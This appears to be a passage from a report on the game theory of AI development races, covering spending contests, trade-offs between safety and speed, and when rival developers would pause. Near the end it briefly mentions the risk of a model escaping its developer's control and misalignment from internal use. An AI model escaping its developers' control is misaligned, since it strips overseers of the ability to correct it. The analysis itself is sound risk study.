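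Some developers may also be less efficient than others. Suppose two developers are equally efficient and a third has to spend twice as much for the same effect. If the two efficient ones spend $2.5 trillion each, the third would have to spend at least $2 to raise its expected winnings by $2, so it has nothing to gain by entering. Total spending is then $5 trillion, against $6.7 trillion with three equal rivals. A developer that is just as efficient as the first two but values the prize half as much would stay out too.

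### When the biggest spender always wins

In Tullock's lottery, a developer can spend the most and still lose. If the first developer to build superhuman AI wins the whole prize, and spending more reliably speeds up development, a better model is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays what they bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) note in *The all-pay-auction with complete information* that economists widely use this auction to model research and development races.

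No bidder can settle on a predictable amount, because a rival could win by bidding slightly more. With two equal bidders and a prize of $10 trillion, the equilibrium is for each to choose at random, with every bid from zero to $10 trillion equally likely. A bid of $4 trillion then wins 40% of the time, so its expected winnings are $4 trillion, which equals its cost, and the same is true of every other bid in the range. Each bidder spends $5 trillion on average, so their expected total spending equals the prize and neither expects a profit. Real companies don't set their budgets at random, but their rivals may be unable to predict them, which has much the same effect.

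*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* points out that rivals can together spend more than the prize is worth in a particular contest, although they can't do so on average in equilibrium. Two equal bidders together spend more than the prize half the time. If the prize were $10 trillion, they would spend more than $12 trillion between them in about a third of auctions.

Spending can go higher still if rivals see each other's bids and keep raising their own. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay what they bid. Suppose the prize is $10 trillion, developer A has bid $9 trillion and developer B has bid $9.5 trillion. If A stops, it loses $9 trillion. If A raises its bid to $10 trillion and B gives up, A breaks even. But B would lose $9.5 trillion by giving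 up, so it may bid $10.5 trillion in the hope of losing only $0.5 trillion.

Each of these raises costs $1 trillion and is worth making if the other side is more than 10% likely to give up. Under the marginal rule, money already spent doesn't count, so a series of individually sensible raises can take total spending past twice the prize. Developers who foresaw this would have a good reason to stop early or make a deal. An AI developer that comes second also loses less than the second-place bidder in Shubik's auction, because it can still use its data centres to serve customers.

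Overspending is common in laboratory contests. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* lists several experiments in which the participants together spent more than the prize was worth. In one of them, this overspending was especially common when the prize was small, so people may be more careful with trillions of dollars at stake. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows mathematically that a large enough group of sufficiently overconfident players can together spend more than the prize is worth.

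Overestimating the prize has a similar effect. Three rivals in Tullock's contest together spend two-thirds of what they believe the prize is worth, so if they overestimate it by more than 50%, they will spend more than it is really worth.

### Patent races and the cost of being behind

In models of patent races, the date of a discovery is uncertain, and a firm can spend more to make it come sooner. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for its research up front. When another firm enters the race, each firm is less likely to win and invests less, but the discovery still tends to come sooner because more firms are looking for it.

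In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. With this change, adding a rival makes each firm spend faster. Waiting is riskier, and a firm that hurries probably won't have to keep up the higher spending for years, because the race will probably end soon.

AI developers have both kinds of cost. They pay for electricity and some rented chips as they use them. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that the company buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. That part of its spending is closer to Loury's model, so a new rival would not necessarily make Anthropic sign larger contracts.

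In models that Christopher Harris and John Vickers published in 1985 and 1987, firms can see and respond to each other's progress. A firm that is far behind may give up because its small chance of winning isn't worth the cost of catching up. The leader can then ease off as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call this "the discouragement of laggards". A large lead can therefore reduce spending by both sides.

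How large the lead has to be depends on how much timing matters. Suppose two developers compete for $10 trillion under Gan's formula. If each month of head start multiplies the odds by 1.08, gaining a month is worth about $190 billion to a developer level with its rival and still about $160 billion to one a year behind. If each month multiplies the odds by 1.65, which is closer to winner-takes-all, gaining a month is worth $1.2 trillion to the level developer and only $16 billion to the one a year behind.

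Rivals may not all spend heavily on compute once somebody has human-level AI. If being first is decisive, developers a few months apart have a strong reason to spend, but one that is far behind may have almost none. The leader's automated researchers could also widen the gap quickly, which would make more rivals give up. A follower that can copy the leader cheaply has more reason to stay in the race, as does a government that expects the winner to dominate it.

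### What would hold spending down

Three developers would together spend $6.7 trillion only if the winner kept the whole $10 trillion, no disaster destroyed it, and somebody was willing to fund them, all of which are doubtful.

Much of the value of superhuman AI would go to customers, to governments through taxes, and to other developers. In his model of racing labs, Gan assumes that half of the industry's value goes to the developers whether they win or lose. If the whole industry is worth $10 trillion, the developers are competing for only $5 trillion, and three rivals in Tullock's contest would spend a total of $3.3 trillion.

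A disaster could also destroy the prize, whoever caused it. If the chance of that is 25%, a $10 trillion prize has an expected value of $7.5 trillion, and three rivals spend $5 trillion in total. Gan takes a higher figure, 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. At that probability, the prize's expected value is $2.5 trillion and the rivals spend $1.7 trillion in total. Spending that speeds up development may also make a disaster more likely, which would lower the prize's expected value further.

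These reductions multiply. If half of the industry's value is up for competition, the chance of disaster is 25%, and research speed grows with the square root of spending, the total falls from $6.7 trillion to about $1.25 trillion. That is still enormous, but since three plausible assumptions can change the total fivefold, the theory provides only a very rough estimate.

Developers also need someone to lend or invest the money. Suppose a lender is repaid only if its borrower wins. To break even on a $2.2 trillion loan to one of three equal rivals, it would need a promised repayment of at least $6.7 trillion. A $10 trillion prize would cover that, but the lender has to believe in both the prize and the borrower's chances. If all three borrowers claim a 50% chance of winning, they can't all be right, and lenders may not be able to tell who is exaggerating.

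If lenders and investors provide no more than $500 billion to each developer, the three spend $1.5 trillion together. Spending another dollar would still raise each developer's expected winnings by about $4.40, so they would have a strong reason to seek money from other sources, including governments.

The supply of chips limits compute more than it limits spending. Suppose supply is fixed and three developers bid equally for it. If one doubles its spending, total spending and the price of chips both rise by a third. Its share of the chips goes from a third to a half, so it gets 1.5 times as much compute for twice the money. If all three double their spending, the price doubles and none of them gets more compute. As long as each developer's chance of winning depends on its share of the chips, Tullock's formula still applies, but the extra money goes to the companies that make and own the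 chips. Higher prices would eventually lead to more factories, though probably not during a takeoff that lasts only months.

### Moving compute from customers to research

The quickest way for a developer to get more research compute is to divert it from serving customers. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so the chips it diverted would mostly have been earning money, and the main cost of moving them would be that lost revenue.

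Gan wrote his paper on dividing compute to ask who should pay for safety research, but its formula also shows how much time a developer could save by moving compute from customers to research. The formula gives the length of the takeoff, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months if half of the developer's compute goes to research. The formula assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. The takeoff's length in months, T, then satisfies 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x), where x is the share of compute that goes to research.

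Suppose a developer starts by using 50% of its compute for research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers, who pay it $10 billion a month. Its revenue is proportional to the compute used to serve them. It has two equal rivals that don't respond, the prize is $10 trillion, and each month of head start multiplies its odds of winning by 1.08.

| Research share | Customer share | Length of takeoff | Revenue lost during takeoff | Chance of winning | Value of the higher chance |
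|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18.0 months | none | 33.3% | none |
| 70% | 25% | 16.2 months | $72 billion | 36.4% | $311 billion |
| 95% | 0% | 14.6 months | $146 billion | 39.2% | $585 billion |

Raising the research share to 70% costs $72 billion and has an expected gain of $311 billion. In this example, the developer would do even better by cutting customers off completely. The move to 70% would break even with a prize of about $2.3 trillion, so if a 75% chance of disaster reduced the prize to $2.5 trillion, the developer would gain almost nothing from it.

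If the two rivals also move to 70%, the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone's chance goes back to one-third, each developer loses $72 billion, and all three finish almost two months earlier.

The revenue loss could be smaller than the table suggests, because a developer would drop its least profitable uses first. If revenue followed the square root of customer compute, as Gan assumes for the value of customer services, the move to 70% would cost about $41 billion instead of $72 billion. And if the developer could switch its research chips to serving customers when the takeoff ended, it would earn back about $20 billion by the time the takeoff would otherwise have ended.

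The example leaves out other costs. Customers who lost service might move to a rival and help pay for its research. Lenders might also lose confidence in a developer that gave up much of its income while still owing money on multi-year contracts. Some chips are also better suited to one job than the other. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its infrastructure may be poorly suited to its needs if they change.

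Some developers also have less compute to move to research than the one in the example. By Gan's reading of the filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. If all the rest already went to research, adding the customers' share would make research only about 17% faster. But the rest also includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic may have more compute to move than the paying customers' share.

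The developer in the example could also divert the 5% of its compute that it uses for safety research. This would shorten the takeoff by about two weeks without reducing revenue. Leaving aside any increase in the risk of disaster, those two weeks would be worth about $90 billion.

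## Game theory: how a race lowers safety effort

A developer that cuts safety work saves time but makes a disaster more likely. Since a disaster would destroy the developer's own prize along with everyone else's, even a selfish developer has some reason to be careful. Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety it would give up for a better chance of winning, and what increases that amount.

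### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

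Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.1, a team can gain far more by dropping its precautions than by being more capable. If µ is 10, capability usually decides the race.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

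Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain from the cut is εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

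If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', similar reasoning shows that a team with capability c chooses safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful, and the most capable team still wins. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is at most en − e + 1.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win, again up to 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better by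 lowering its own safety enough to win.

With µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Extra teams make the race closer. When all n teams know each other's capability, the leader's average lead is µ/(n + 1). With µ = 1.5, that is 0.5 for two teams and 0.25 for five. The leader puts less effort into safety as its lead shrinks.

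### Why more information can raise the risk

The jump from 25% to 50% for two teams happens because more capable teams choose to be safer, which bunches the scores together. Scores spread over 1.5 points when teams know nothing, since they all choose the same safety level, but over only 0.75 points when teams know their own capability and choose s = c/2. A small cut in safety is then twice as likely to put a team ahead of its rival.

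Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the chance of disaster. A team with a capability of 1.4 that knows nothing about its only rival chooses a safety level of 0.7, which leaves a 30% chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.3, its lead is only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.2, it can choose complete safety. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster only slightly, from 50% to 52%. The increase comes from leads greater than 1, because a team with a lead of 1.2 can't be any safer than one with a lead of 1.

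The difference is larger when capability matters more. If µ = 3, the three risks for two teams are 0%, 15% and 30%. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. Once the teams know each other's capability, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close.

This finding depends on enmity and on the rule that the highest score always wins. With µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 0.5, public information is slightly safer than private information for two teams, with a risk of 30% rather than 33%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a higher score only improves the odds of winning. In this version, revealing everyone's capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only in highly decisive races, where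 a small lead almost guarantees victory. In other races, the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the harm of discovering a small one.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants democracies to build a large lead partly because it would give them time for safety work. The formula s = Δ/e partly supports his argument. Suppose complete safety would take 12 extra months, the leader is three months ahead and e = 1. The leader then has time for only a quarter of the precautions, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. It would need a 12-month lead to be completely safe.

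With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader could spend six months on safety, twice its lead, because its rival would rather let it win than take the risks needed to overtake it. So a developer that can't lengthen its lead may still gain time for safety work by making its victory less frightening to others.

The leader also has to know that it is ahead in order to use its lead for safety. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses the same safety level whether its closest rival is two weeks or two years behind. A government that wants the leader to use its lead this way therefore has a reason to find out how far behind the others are, although the answer could be alarming.

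Armstrong and colleagues assume that a runner-up gives up once overtaking is too risky to be worthwhile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race between two states in which the one behind can still win by deploying a technology it doesn't fully understand. The lagging state takes that gamble if enmity is high and it is fairly capable. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. Total risk can fall if the lagging state catches up, because it can then compete with a safer version of the technology. If the lagging state is so far behind that even reckless deployment offers little chance of winning, it usually waits, and the risk is low.

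A lead of a few months could therefore be long enough to make a capable rival desperate but too short to allow much safety work. Whether this is so depends on how much the rival fears losing, which is an input to the models.

### Gan's model of the takeoff

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developers choose how fast to go, but their safety effort is fixed at 5% of their compute. Each developer picks one research share for the whole takeoff and leaves the rest of its compute to customers. As in the previous section, a research share of 50% gives a takeoff of 18 months.

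The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It has two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, so it adds up with every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it adds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

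In this formula, e is the constant 2.718, not enmity. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise be. A slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger there. With Gan's numbers, slowing down from full speed reduces the total danger.

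The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%. Three-quarters of that hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months of the takeoff.

If no catastrophe destroys everyone's stakes, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three of these businesses. The chance of winning depends on arrival dates through the formula from the previous section, known as a logit contest, in which each month of head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.08.

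### What a month of delay costs

If one of three evenly matched developers takes a month longer, it reduces the cumulative hazard of its own project by some amount V, which Gan calls the value of a month. Each project produces a third of the industry's hazard, so the delay cuts the industry's total by V/3. All three developers benefit, but when deciding whether to slow down, the developer counts only the benefit to itself. It ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two, which is the hazard externality.

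Delaying by a month lowers the developer's expected payoff by 0.25% because the payoff arrives later, and by another 2.5% because the developer's chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. The developer will accept the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

If the three developers set a common pace instead, they would count the whole reduction V. None would lose its place in the race, because all would arrive a month later. They would accept the delay if V were at least 0.25%.

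Gan divides the 8.3% into 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. The contest's part is so large because the developer counts only a third of the hazard it prevents, which triples the cut needed to make up for its 2.5% loss. Removing either force slows the race dramatically:

| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
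|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, with no reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months comes from putting a 3.1% research share into Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.

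The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points if it is done first, but only 27 if developers already take into account all the hazard they create. The contest and developers' disregard for some of that hazard make each other worse, so it would be misleading to attribute nine-tenths of the problem to the contest.

### How much depends on the assumptions

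Gan took the 75% as an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario and fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed research share of 50%, so the model can't confirm that developers would race this fast. It shows how strong their incentives would have to be if they did, and how much difference a common rule would make.

The best common rule in the model nearly halts capability research, because it maximises the developers' joint payoff and doesn't count what customers would lose by waiting. If the rule is allowed to delay superhuman AI by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%, which is much worse than 6% but much better than 75%.

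Gan also starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then reduces it to 3.8%, with developers using 0.72% of their compute for research and takeoff lasting about 48 months. A racing developer would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by as little as 1.7%. Because Gan again assumes that racing developers use half of their compute for research, a much weaker contest is enough to explain their pace. A month's head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.01 instead of 1.08.

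If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts such low figures can still expect developers to go faster than they would jointly choose, but this model gives no reason to attribute the extra speed to the prize.

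One developer acting alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. In Gan's baseline, the others would not respond to a small reduction by one developer, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. Developers in his model can't change pace partway, while those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can pause when their capabilities get ahead of safety.

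In Gan's model, developers would also slow to the common pace if they published all their capability research immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would bring the danger closer for every developer, including itself. In practice, developers publish late and incompletely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### How the number of developers changes the risk

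With two developers instead of three, each uses 11% of its compute for research, the takeoff lasts 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each uses the model's maximum of 95%, the takeoff lasts less than 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. A developer with more rivals takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from.

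These figures apply when adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each project instead brings its own fixed danger, developers may slow down as more join, but Gan finds that total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five.

Armstrong and colleagues find one exception, in which extra teams reduce the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a larger field is less likely to produce a weak and therefore reckless winner.

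In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed, so human-level AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching human-level AI is negative.

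A firm can have good reason to join a race it considers dangerous. Suppose the winner would gain 10 from success, every firm would lose 20 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built the system. But if a rival will build it anyway with the same risk, a firm that stays out expects −8, which is worse than winning. Dziuda makes the same point in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

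*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a shared catastrophe, however large, can cancel out of each racer's decision. In the example, raising the loss in a disaster from 20 to 200 lowers the value of winning to −74 and the value of staying out to −80, but winning is still better by 6. This holds only if the rival is just as likely to cause a disaster. If the firm thought its own system had a 45% chance of disaster and its rival's had 40%, a loss of 200 would keep it out of the race.

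Merging developers would reduce competition, but taking away their resources wouldn't necessarily help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring human-level AI sooner. Whether extra resources make that AI more or less dangerous if it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, they can make it safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed.

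### When safety gains lead to faster racing

A government could require developers to use more compute for safety without regulating their speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%. Raising it to 25% lowers the chance to 53.6%, but developers also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. Combining the 25% safety share with a common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

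If developers had kept their research share at 50%, Gan's hazard formula implies that a 25% safety share would have reduced the chance of catastrophe to about 46%. Their faster pace therefore cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Gan reports a similar effect when safety research becomes more productive. If it produces 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but developers raise their research share to 61% and the chance falls only to 66%. In his other cases with more productive safety research, the faster pace cancels up to 34% of the reduction.

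Most of the gain remains, so the model is not a reason to oppose safety research. But it suggests that measures like the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, would achieve less than the same safety effort at a fixed pace.

Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In their model, states can deploy the most powerful version of the technology or a weaker version that they understand better. They avoid the powerful version if it is dangerous enough, but research that makes it somewhat safer can lead them to deploy it.

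In an example with low enmity, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that each use of the most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster. Above about 20%, neither state uses that version before one of them fully masters the technology. Between 17% and 20%, they use it when level, but a lagging state waits. Below 17%, both use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. A safety advance that cut the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would therefore move both states from avoiding the most powerful version to using it at every stage, and would raise the total risk.

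Further advances would reduce the risk again. When enmity is high, states are already willing to use powerful but more dangerous versions, so safety research is more likely to help from the start. Safety research raises the risk only if fear is holding developers back. In Gan's race they are already going fast, which may be why safety research keeps most of its benefit there.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

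Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether developers would become safer if someone changed the price of compute. Their developers divide the compute they buy between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding it. A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure how much extra compute helps. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

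Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer doubles its compute for both purposes. This multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If its chance of avoiding disaster started at 75%, it would rise to 81% with θ = 0 and fall to 68% with θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, making compute more expensive improves safety if θ is greater than α/β and reduces safety if θ is smaller. They solved the game by computer for many combinations of values, so these results are patterns in the model, not proofs.

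A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the outcome as safe as anyone wants, because its rivals stop being a threat and it can use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can make the outcome less safe, since rivals may cut safety to keep up. When higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a modest subsidy usually does more good, or less harm, if it goes to the stronger developer.

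Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire because its rivals may take more risks to catch up. A careful developer would give up less safety if a rival got the subsidy instead. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that thinks safety is hard works reliably only when its rival thinks safety is almost trivial. Jensen suggests in his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than general subsidies.

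### When safety helps a product win

Most of these results assume that safety work slows a developer down. The main objection is that customers also want safe products. A developer whose AI agent deletes files or leaks secrets will lose business, and the work that prevents these failures may also prevent more serious ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects government and business customers to be more risk-averse than consumers, so a developer that depends on those customers has a commercial reason to invest in safety.

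The Armstrong model can include this benefit. Suppose each unit of safety still lowers a team's score by one point, but customers' response adds back b points. The score becomes c − (1 − b)s. If b is greater than 1, safety improves a team's chance of winning, so every team chooses complete safety and the race no longer causes disasters.

If b is one half, safety slows a team half as much, which has the same effect as doubling µ. A leader can therefore choose twice as much safety with the same lead. With µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the three risks for two teams fall from 25%, 50% and 52% to 0%, 15% and 30%. For five teams they fall from 70%, 75% and 75% to 40%, 50% and 54%, so a crowded race is still very dangerous even when customers make up for half of the slowdown.

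In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ is low or negative when safety helps a product succeed, as it does for self-driving cars, which nobody would buy unless they were safe. Some of their policy conclusions then reverse. Cheaper compute makes identical developers safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster and θ is below −1, a subsidy should go to the weaker developer instead of the stronger one, because a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

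The objection affects Gan's results less, because his developers endanger each other by going fast even when their safety effort is high. If customers persuaded every developer to use 25% of its compute for safety, the effect in his model would be the same as if a government required it, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. But his developers ignore the revenue they lose by taking compute away from customers, and counting it would give them a reason to slow down.

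Customers can reward only the kinds of safety they notice. A customer can tell when an AI agent breaks its software, but it can't easily tell whether the next model will escape its developer's control, and it wouldn't bear most of the resulting harm. CNAS warns that internal use of AI may hide what developers are doing and create misuse and misalignment risks that governments find hard to manage. In a takeoff, a developer would have good reason to use its strongest systems for its own research before selling them, so the most dangerous models might have no outside customers.

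## Game theory: when racing developers would stop

Real developers can watch the danger grow and stop partway, unlike those in Gan's model. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange and study when rivals would stop without being forced to.

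### The stopping rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equal firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, both face a yearly hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. Once both firms stop, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

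A firm should continue as long as advancing raises its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard. If another year of progress adds 5% to all its future profits, the firm continues when the hazard is 1% and stops when it reaches 5%. Impatience makes no difference, because the gain and the possible loss apply to the same future profits.

If the hazard starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches 5% after 2.3 years, with a 5.6% chance of disaster by then. Suppose a year of progress by the rival costs a firm 3% of its profit, so that each gains only 2% a year when both advance. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop when the hazard reached 2%, after one year, with a 1.4% chance of disaster by then. Without that commitment, they continue to 5% because each ignores the 3% its progress costs the other.

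### Why it matters whether rivals can see each other stop

The 5% rule applies to a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops while its rival continues falls behind and is still in danger, so it may prefer to keep racing well past 5%.

This problem disappears if the firms can observe each other perfectly. Suppose the hazard reaches 5% and firm A stops. Firm B sees this at once and stops too, because it now has nothing to gain by going on alone. A can predict B's response, so it knows it can end the danger by stopping, without losing its position. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms never develop the technology past this point in any equilibrium, and note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

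If news of a stop arrives late, A is exposed in the meantime. The table uses an example from the paper in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year, and future profit is discounted at 10% a year. Racing for a year brings a 63% chance of disaster, and news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive.

| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
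|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now and the rival never does | 0.7 |

In this example, a firm gets 3.2 from stopping first and 1.2 from racing until disaster, even with a two-year detection delay. The delay would have to average more than 15 years before endless racing could sustain itself. With a gain of 5%, a loss of 2.5% from the rival's progress and a hazard of 6%, that threshold is seven years. Slow detection alone is therefore unlikely to keep two firms racing forever if each is sure that the other is rational. But each firm would still prefer to stop second, which yields 5.5 instead of 3.2, so both may keep racing for a while and go too far.

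### Low, middle and high trust

The results change when a firm thinks its rival may be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy" type, which never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. In the example with a two-year delay, two rational firms always race until disaster if trust is below about 9%, because a firm that stops is too likely to get a payoff of 0.7 instead of 1.2.

When trust is between 9% and 17%, there are two equilibria. Two rational firms may both stop at once, if each expects the other to, or they may both race forever. Neither will stop first without that expectation. Above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk, so endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50% trust, the chance that they never stop is at most 4.4%.

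Those levels are low only because the technology in the example is so dangerous that stopping has a large benefit. With the 5% gain and 6% hazard, a firm needs about 60% trust before it will stop, and even instant detection lowers that only to 44%. Some trust is still necessary because monitoring can confirm that a rival has stopped only after it has done so.

Better monitoring can even prevent a stop that slower monitoring would allow. Suppose trust in the dangerous example is about 8%. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof that the other has kept its word would mean years of danger. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months, because a rational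 rival will then follow quickly. In the less dangerous example, with 80% trust, the firms likewise fail to stop when the delay is between about 4.5 and 11 years.

### If the danger outlasts the race

A powerful system can remain dangerous after its developer stops improving it. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in this case, a firm stops when the rise in the hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard, exceeds its gain from advancing. Suppose the gain is 5%, the discount rate is 10% and the hazard rises by one percentage point a year. At a current hazard of 5%, the ratio is 1/15, or 6.7%, so the firm stops. At a current hazard of 20%, it is 1/30, or 3.3%, so the firm continues.

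A firm that already expects to lose everything has little left to protect by stopping. If developers are in that position during the takeoff, waiting until the danger is obvious could be a mistake, because they may by then have less reason to stop than they had earlier.

### Pacing alongside safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models a lasting danger, and it lets firms switch at any time to any speed from a full pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the highest level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no hazard while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on how far the leader is past the threshold, and a pause removes the hazard only once the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

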